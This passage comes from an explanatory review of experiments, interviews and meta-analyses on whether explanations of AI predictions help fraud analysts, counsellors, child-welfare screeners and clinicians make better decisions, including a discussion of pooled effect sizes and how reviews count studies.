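| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
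| With random factors | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant factors | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

In the second experiment, the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue over the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The random factors did about as well as the real explanations.

#### How much did the conclusion change?

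Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. The two experiments therefore disagree less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They differ more clearly on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost 6 points in the second.

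Several parts of the design changed at once, so nobody can say which one caused the reversal. But the published figures show how much the fraud rate matters. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. Yet if fraudulent and legitimate purchases had similar values, that analyst would lose about 13% of the revenue, more than the real analysts did.

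The fraud rate can also change how explanations compare with the score alone. In the second experiment, the analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations, but they also tended to block slightly fewer legitimate purchases when they saw explanations. At a 15% fraud rate, these differences roughly cancel out. If half the purchases had been fraudulent and the analysts had behaved in the same way, their accuracy would have been about 69% with the score alone and 64% to 65% with explanations. The explanations would then have looked harmful. (The difference in frauds caught was not statistically significant, so they may not really have been.)

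Unlike in the first experiment, the analysts could escalate purchases, and the score cut escalations from 5.9% of purchases to 2.2%. Each escalation takes ten minutes, so this reduction accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved per purchase.

#### The analysts liked the explanations anyway

The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions when they saw only the score, and 27% to 36% when they also saw real explanations. They rated the information as high quality for 54% of purchases with the score alone and for 60% to 68% with explanations. LIME scored highest on both measures, although the analysts lost the most revenue with it. That loss could have been due to chance.

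The analysts rated the information lower when it came with fake explanations than when it came with no explanation. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a meaningless one, but their decisions were about equally good with either.

In the first experiment, the analysts' ratings did reflect their speed. They rated LIME lowest for helping them decide quickly, and they were slowest with it. Experts may find it easier to notice that an explanation has slowed them down than that it has led them to a wrong answer, especially if nobody tells them the right one.

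The three analysts were all the fraud analysts the partner organisation had, but they are too few to represent the profession. They saw the kinds of explanation in a fixed order, with the fake ones last, and may have learned to ignore explanations by then. One analyst said they worked faster once they stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another carefully double-checked them. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that analysts might not take time for such checks at work, so explanations may slow them less there.

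### Explanations used on live cases

Very little evidence comes from explanations in everyday use. The retailer was using the fraud model at the time, but the analysts reviewed old purchases. None of the medical trials described above tested explanations in the care of current patients. One obstacle, according to *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026), is that an AI system generally must be certified as a medical device before it can be tested in live care. Developers must demonstrate the system's transparency to get it certified, but live testing would be the best way to learn how clinicians interpret its explanations.

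*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with live cases at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors there must judge how likely each newly registered person is to remain unemployed for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, the researchers gave counsellors at six job centres a model's risk rating for each person. At three of the centres, 79 counsellors also saw six factors chosen by SHAP, while 77 counsellors at the other three did not. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it with their own. The researchers later collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

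Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation conflicted with what they already believed about a factor. For example, the model tended to rate college graduates as higher risk, which might surprise a counsellor who sees education as an advantage. Wan and colleagues argue that such a conflict draws the counsellor's attention to one factor and away from the rest of the case.

That result doesn't show that explanations made decisions worse overall. With only three job centres in each group, one unusual office could affect the comparison, and the pandemic disrupted the job market partway through. In live cases, unlike old ones, a rating can also affect the outcome. A counsellor who rates someone as high-risk may give them more help, and if that person then finds work, the rating will look wrong.

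A field experiment at a fashion company also suggests that people can misuse a model they think they understand. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared how employees used an interpretable model and an uninterpretable one. According to MIT Sloan, employees accepted fewer suggestions from the interpretable model because they made up stories about how it worked and often overruled it on that basis. The two models were different, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding an explanation to the same advice.

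### Child-welfare screeners

Child-welfare screeners decide whether a report of possible abuse needs further investigation. *Sibyl* (2021) describes work with 19 of them in a Colorado county. The screeners, in three teams, discussed reports the county had already handled. Each report came with a model's score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years. All three teams had reservations and tended to disregard a score that conflicted with their own view. One team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it properly.

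In a later test, 13 screeners reviewed written reports with a score and several kinds of explanation. They called a list of SHAP scores helpful in 91.8% of 73 case reviews. Twelve data and social scientists with no experience of child-welfare screening called the same list helpful in 90.7% of their reviews, so the high figure may have little to do with expertise. The screeners' most common stated reason for trusting a prediction was that the score matched their intuition.

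The researchers did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. They used artificial case data to protect families' privacy, so they had no real outcomes to check the decisions against.

### When two explanations of one prediction conflict

Explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. In Jesus and colleagues' experiment, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed factors, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5%.

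Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units to find out how clinicians react to such conflicts. The clinicians saw a prototype that predicts patients' deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They reviewed two patients whose deterioration it had predicted correctly, each with two explanations from different methods. For the first patient, one explanation listed the vital sign that triggered the hospital's alarm as the main factor, and the other left it out. For the second, both explanations included the sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

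The clinicians were not greatly concerned about the conflicts, provided the alert was accurate. Twelve of the 14 talked about using an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But three warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them, and one senior doctor said information out of context was "sufficient to make me less certain".

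Every prediction in the interviews was correct, but a clinician at the bedside doesn't yet know whether an alert is right. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, a poor explanation sometimes helped doctors notice a wrong diagnosis. Clinicians who ignore a strange explanation because they assume the alert is accurate would miss this sign of an error.

Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as clinicians get used to it. This is plausible, but it rests on what the clinicians expected to happen, because the researchers interviewed them about a prototype and did not follow them over time.

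### Three explanations of a heart patient's risk

Haas and colleagues interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. All 15 saw three explanations of the same patient's risk:

- A SHAP bar chart showed how much each blood value had influenced the prediction.
- A table of counterfactual explanations gave three sets of changed values that would alter the predicted risk.
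- Anchors, a method that produces simple rules, gave conditions on two blood values that were enough to put the patient in the range from 67% to 100%.

Twelve participants ranked SHAP first. Ten said it matched their own clinical reasoning, and one cardiologist said they would have guessed its top factor, a blood marker of heart strain called NT-proBNP. Ten found the Anchors rule too simple to add much, and one complained that they already knew it. Since participants treated familiar content as a strength in SHAP but a weakness in Anchors, they may have preferred SHAP largely because of its bar chart.

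The interviews also revealed misunderstandings that a preference ranking would not have shown. Six participants at first mistook the three rows of the counterfactual table for measurements taken over time. Even so, 12 of the 15 said the table helped them understand the prediction. Others saw a danger in treating it as advice. The table showed the risk falling as haemoglobin rose, and one cardiologist feared this might lead someone to give an inappropriate blood transfusion.

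### Psychologists test a screening tool

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for a Danish online therapy clinic and let them use a working prototype. For four invented patients, the AI predicted which of four treatments was suitable, showed how uncertain the prediction was, and listed the factors for and against it.

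The explanations sometimes helped the psychologists notice information they had overlooked. One patient had low scores on every questionnaire, and several participants noticed only from the explanation that the patient had reported a phobia. Another participant realised this from the prediction alone. The study can't show how often the explanation was necessary, because nobody used the tool without one.

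The psychologists trusted the AI more when it agreed with them. One admitted that agreement was weak evidence: "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". Kelly and colleagues had trained the model on treatment choices made by the clinic's own psychologists, so it could agree with the participants by repeating their team's mistakes. The participants saw no figures for the model's accuracy and said they would want them before relying on it.

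### What experts mention that trials leave out

Clinicians worry about how a tool will fit into a working day. Seven of Haas and colleagues' participants thought the counterfactual table took too much time. The intensive care clinicians were concerned that frequent false alarms would lead staff to ignore alerts. A trial can measure how many seconds an explanation adds to each case, as Kayser and colleagues did, but it cannot show which other patient has to wait as a result.

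Experts also feel responsible for what happens to people after a decision. The Danish psychologists were willing to let the AI send clear cases on to an interview, but one said that using it to turn people away would be a problem. Wrongly accepting a patient can also hurt them, because they might spend an hour describing painful experiences and then hear that the clinic can't treat them. In Australia, a junior doctor predicted that AI alerts would become "bargaining chips" when team members disagreed about a patient.

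Interviews can also reveal good reasons for ignoring a tool. The Danish psychologists get much of their information from what patients write in their own words, which the AI did not use. These texts may mention suicidal thoughts. One Colorado screener trusted a score less because the report was a matter for the police, not for child protection. In a trial, rejecting the AI's advice for such a reason could count as under-reliance.

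### Wanting an explanation and benefiting from it

Experts sometimes say they need an explanation and then don't find it helpful. Before the Colorado test, screeners were interested in how the score would change if facts about a child were different. When they had a tool for this, they called it helpful in only 16.4% of case reviews. They had also wanted to know how the model arrived at its predictions, but none of them ever said that a page about how it works in general was helpful.

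Experts may want explanations for reasons other than accuracy. Some of Haas and colleagues' participants thought the SHAP chart would help them talk to patients or colleagues, and the intensive care clinicians saw explanations as a way for junior staff to learn. Researchers would have to measure these possible benefits separately, for example by testing what patients understood or how junior staff performed without the AI.

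The fraud analysts are the only experts in this section who were both interviewed and tested against known outcomes. One told Amarasinghe and colleagues that explanations could help by pointing to parts of the data worth checking, but the experiment found no improvement in the analysts' decisions. The analysts also suggested showing how accurate an explanation had been on earlier purchases and putting all the important information in one window. Researchers could test both ideas by comparing a screen with these changes to the score alone.

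## What reviews and pooled results show

A study of three fraud analysts or ten sonographers can't show whether explanations generally improve decisions, so reviewers combine many experiments. Some average the measured effects, which is called pooling or meta-analysis. Others count how many studies found an improvement. Reviews that counted studies found much more support for explanations than reviews that pooled effects, partly because the two kinds of review compared explained AI with different baselines.

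### Putting different experiments on one scale

A three-point gain in accuracy means more in a test where everyone scores about the same than in one where scores vary widely. Before averaging, researchers therefore divide each gain by the spread of people's scores:

standardised mean difference = (average score with explanations − average score in the comparison group) / standard deviation of scores

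Suppose doctors reading X-rays average 62% correct on their own, 70% with AI advice alone and 73% with advice and explanations, and their scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. The standardised mean difference for advice with explanations is 3 / 12 = 0.25 compared with advice alone, and 11 / 12 = 0.92 compared with no support. The second figure mostly measures how good the AI's advice is.

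*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people deciding without AI, with AI predictions, and with AI predictions plus explanations. AI predictions tended to make people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change this. A reviewer could legitimately record the experiment as a success for explained AI compared with no AI, or as a null result for explanations compared with predictions alone.

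### Haag's meta-analysis

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools 33 studies from 27 articles. It gives more weight to more precise studies and assumes that the true effect varies between studies.

| Comparison | Participants | Standardised mean difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
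| Explained AI against AI-only support | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, an effect of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations outscores a randomly chosen one without them about 52.5% of the time (95% interval 50.3% to 54.5%), compared with 50% if there were no effect. The same calculation gives 64% for explained AI against no support. In the X-ray example, an effect of 0.09 would mean about one more correct reading per hundred.

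Most of the benefit comes from the AI's advice. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 leaves 0.43 as the advice's share, but this is only a rough estimate because some of the studies had just one of the two comparison groups. According to Haag, a 2022 meta-analysis of nine articles also found a small effect over AI-only support, which was not statistically significant.

#### Weaker studies found larger effects

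Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Typical problems were unclear randomisation and excluding participants after the experiment began. The table shows the effect of adding explanations, compared with AI support alone.

| Risk of bias | Standardised mean difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
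| Some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
| High | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

The differences between the three groups are statistically significant (p = 0.02). Removing the high-risk studies barely changes the pooled effect, which falls from 0.09 to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), although it is no longer significant. The low-risk estimate of 0.05 is more informative. It is compatible with no benefit, and even the top of its interval is a small effect.

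The link with quality is somewhat uncertain. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias. In the comparison with no support, studies with a low risk of bias reported larger effects than those with some concerns (0.62 against 0.37), although that difference could be due to chance.

#### No clear winner among explanation types

Compared with AI-only support, the effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples such as similar past cases, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. The three effects did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49), so the analysis doesn't show that feature attribution works best, even though only its effect was statistically significant. It also doesn't show that the types are equally good, because the intervals for the other two are wide, with the one for counterfactuals running from −0.26 to 0.21.

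### What the pooled figure leaves out

Haag included only studies of these three types, so 0.09 is weak evidence about the written reasons that language models now produce. The outcome was the share of yes-or-no decisions that people got right, which excludes numerical estimates, such as a fetus's age, and measures of time, confidence and over-reliance. Too few studies reported the AI's accuracy for Haag to test whether accuracy changed the effect, so the average mixes experiments with different shares of wrong advice.

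Another rule excluded studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice in one condition can affect results in the next. This precaution is reasonable, but it removed 47 articles from the analysis. Such designs are common in medicine because doctors are hard to recruit, and Kayser and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the glioma experiment and the fetal-age experiment all used them.

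Partly as a result, the analysis contains very few identifiable experts. Haag gives no total, but the article summaries list a medical sample in only one of the 33 studies. Tasks in the others included predicting whether a borrower would repay a loan, spotting fake hotel reviews, deciding whether a mushroom was edible and picking out rotten strawberries. The pooled effect is therefore mainly evidence about non-specialists, and experts might gain more or less.

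The exception is the second of Gombolay and colleagues' two experiments on diagnosing neurological disorders. Explanations did not consistently improve accuracy in either experiment, and people who thought the AI explained itself well tended to make worse decisions. This is only a correlation, but it is evidence against the idea that liking an explanation predicts a better decision.

### Counting studies instead

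*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, most of them heat maps or similar. The reviewers judged that the studies were too different to pool, so they classified the direction of each result:

| What the studies measured | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
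| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions, such as diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness, mostly as rated by clinicians | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

To judge whether explanations improved decisions, the reviewers accepted comparisons with either AI without explanations or no AI at all. So although the table suggests that explanations usually raise trust and improve decisions together, some of the improvement in decisions may come from the AI itself. For example, the reviewers count the glioma experiment as positive because surgeons did better with the AI and its heat map than on their own, but they note elsewhere that the heat map added nothing significant to the prediction.

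The choice of baseline strongly affects whether a study finds a benefit. Suppose Haag's two estimates are exactly right, and 100 research teams each test the same explanations with 40 people per group. About 64 teams would find a statistically significant improvement if they compared explained AI with no support, but only about 6 would if they compared it with AI-only support.

The count also depends on how "positive" is defined. If a reviewer counted every improvement, however small, about 66 of the 100 comparisons with AI-only support would be positive, even though the true effect was only 0.09. If there were no effect, 50 would still be positive. Counting also treats a gain of half a point the same as a gain of ten, and a study of three doctors the same as a study of 90.

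Counting only significant results can also hide a real effect. A reviewer who did this would class 94 of those 100 comparisons as failures and conclude that explanations do nothing, whereas pooling the same data would reveal the small benefit.

#### The better imaging studies

The imaging studies were mostly small, with a median of 10 clinicians. The largest sample was 118 non-experts, although the reviewers counted them in their total of 861 clinicians.

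Three of the eight studies with a low risk of bias are more useful here because they tested what clinicians decided, and none of them supports the favourable count. One is the glioma experiment. In another, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases and became less accurate as the AI's explanations grew more detailed. The third took place in an emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic, where the review reports that 45 physicians saw heat maps on real patients' chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses.

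A study of 92 radiologists reading mammograms also found that heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce over-reliance on wrong advice. The reviewers left it out of the main count because people, not an AI, had designed the explanations.

The reviewers conclude that similar cases, counterfactuals and explanations based on clinical concepts look more promising than heat maps. They may be right, since such explanations could make a doctor compare alternatives instead of just looking at a coloured patch. But the evidence they call strongest for example-based explanations comes from the 118 non-experts, and the two studies they cite on preventing over-reliance had 10 and 16 clinicians. Haag's comparison of explanation types doesn't support the ranking either, although it includes hardly any doctors.

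For some medical AI tools, there are almost no results on explanations to pool. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covers 20 studies of AI for scans at the bedside or in the clinic. Fifteen did not mention explanations, and none tested whether explanations changed a clinician's decision.

### Reviews of trust and of clinical decisions

In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024), Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues found ten studies, published by March 2023, of how explanations affect clinicians' trust in AI. Explanations raised trust in five studies, had no clear effect in three, and could either raise or lower it in two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias. One had only two physicians, and the largest surveyed the attitudes of 295 physicians in Taiwan.

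Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that more trust isn't always better. In one of the ten studies, 41 doctors and pharmacists were more inclined to accept an AI's chemotherapy recommendations when these came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them recognise the wrong recommendations.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies with at least 30 health professionals who had relevant clinical knowledge. Of the 13 that tested how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained AI. The share that found an improvement was 38%, compared with 68% in the imaging review. With so few studies, the difference could be due to chance, but it would be expected if small samples and comparisons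 with unaided clinicians had inflated the imaging review's figure.

Three studies in Jackson and colleagues' review found that explanations made clinicians more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong. Two others found that clinicians trusted the AI less when they saw its explanations of wrong advice, which is how explanations are supposed to work. The review also includes the neurology experiment from Haag's analysis and reports the same pattern, in which experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. Only two of the 45 studies in the review took place in real clinical settings.

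### Could a small average hide large effects?

Someone who favors explanations could reply that 0.09 is an average over very different people, tasks and cases. If explanations help some doctors a great deal and harm others, the average is wrong for both groups. A hospital could then keep the gains by showing explanations only where they help.

Haag's data offer some support for this. About half the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so explanations would have made people less accurate in roughly a third of the comparisons. However, most of this variation came from five of the 68 estimates. Without them, the average was 0.10 and the share of real variation fell to 15%. Removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, but the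 other 63 look very alike, with small effects in most settings researchers have tested.

Differences between individual doctors are harder to establish. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Similar numbers could arise if everyone benefited by the same small amount, so they don't establish that explanations suit some dermatologists and not others. The published effect size implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 10 points. A dermatologist with a constant 80% chance of being right, who read 30 different cases in each condition, would show changes of about that size by luck alone.

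The same caution applies to the sonographers, whose results with explanations also varied widely. To show that a particular doctor benefits from explanations, researchers would have to find that the same doctor improved again on new cases.

The average gain among these dermatologists was larger than Haag's, at roughly 0.25 when divided by the spread of their scores. But *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier experiments, reports that explained advice was no better than plain advice in another set of data from expert dermatologists. Combining the AI's judgements with those people made without seeing its advice raised accuracy by three percentage points.

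The reply is more convincing about cases than about people. Many decisions can change with little net effect when gains on cases where the advice is right offset losses on cases where it is wrong, as partly happened among lay people in Xu and colleagues' skin trial.

Even this pattern doesn't always appear. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could be chance. People may have become slightly more willing to follow any advice, since the effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387). In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual puzzles were no more accurate after seeing an explanation, whether the AI was right or wrong. That experiment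 was too small to rule out a substantial difference between those two cases.

Hidden gains would also be of little use to a hospital that couldn't predict them. Nobody at the bedside knows which advice is wrong, and expertise doesn't reliably predict who benefits. Radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning in Spitzer and colleagues' study, for example, while the neurosurgeons gained almost nothing from heat maps.

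Finding out who benefits would take far larger trials than researchers have run. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, a trial that gave explanations to half its participants would need about 3,900 people, more than four times the number in all 51 imaging studies combined. Detecting a difference of 0.09 in the effect between two equal-sized groups, such as specialists and generalists, would take about four times as many people. A more practical design would turn explanations on and off at random for the same doctors over hundreds of cases, which would show the average effect and whether any doctor's gain was consistent.
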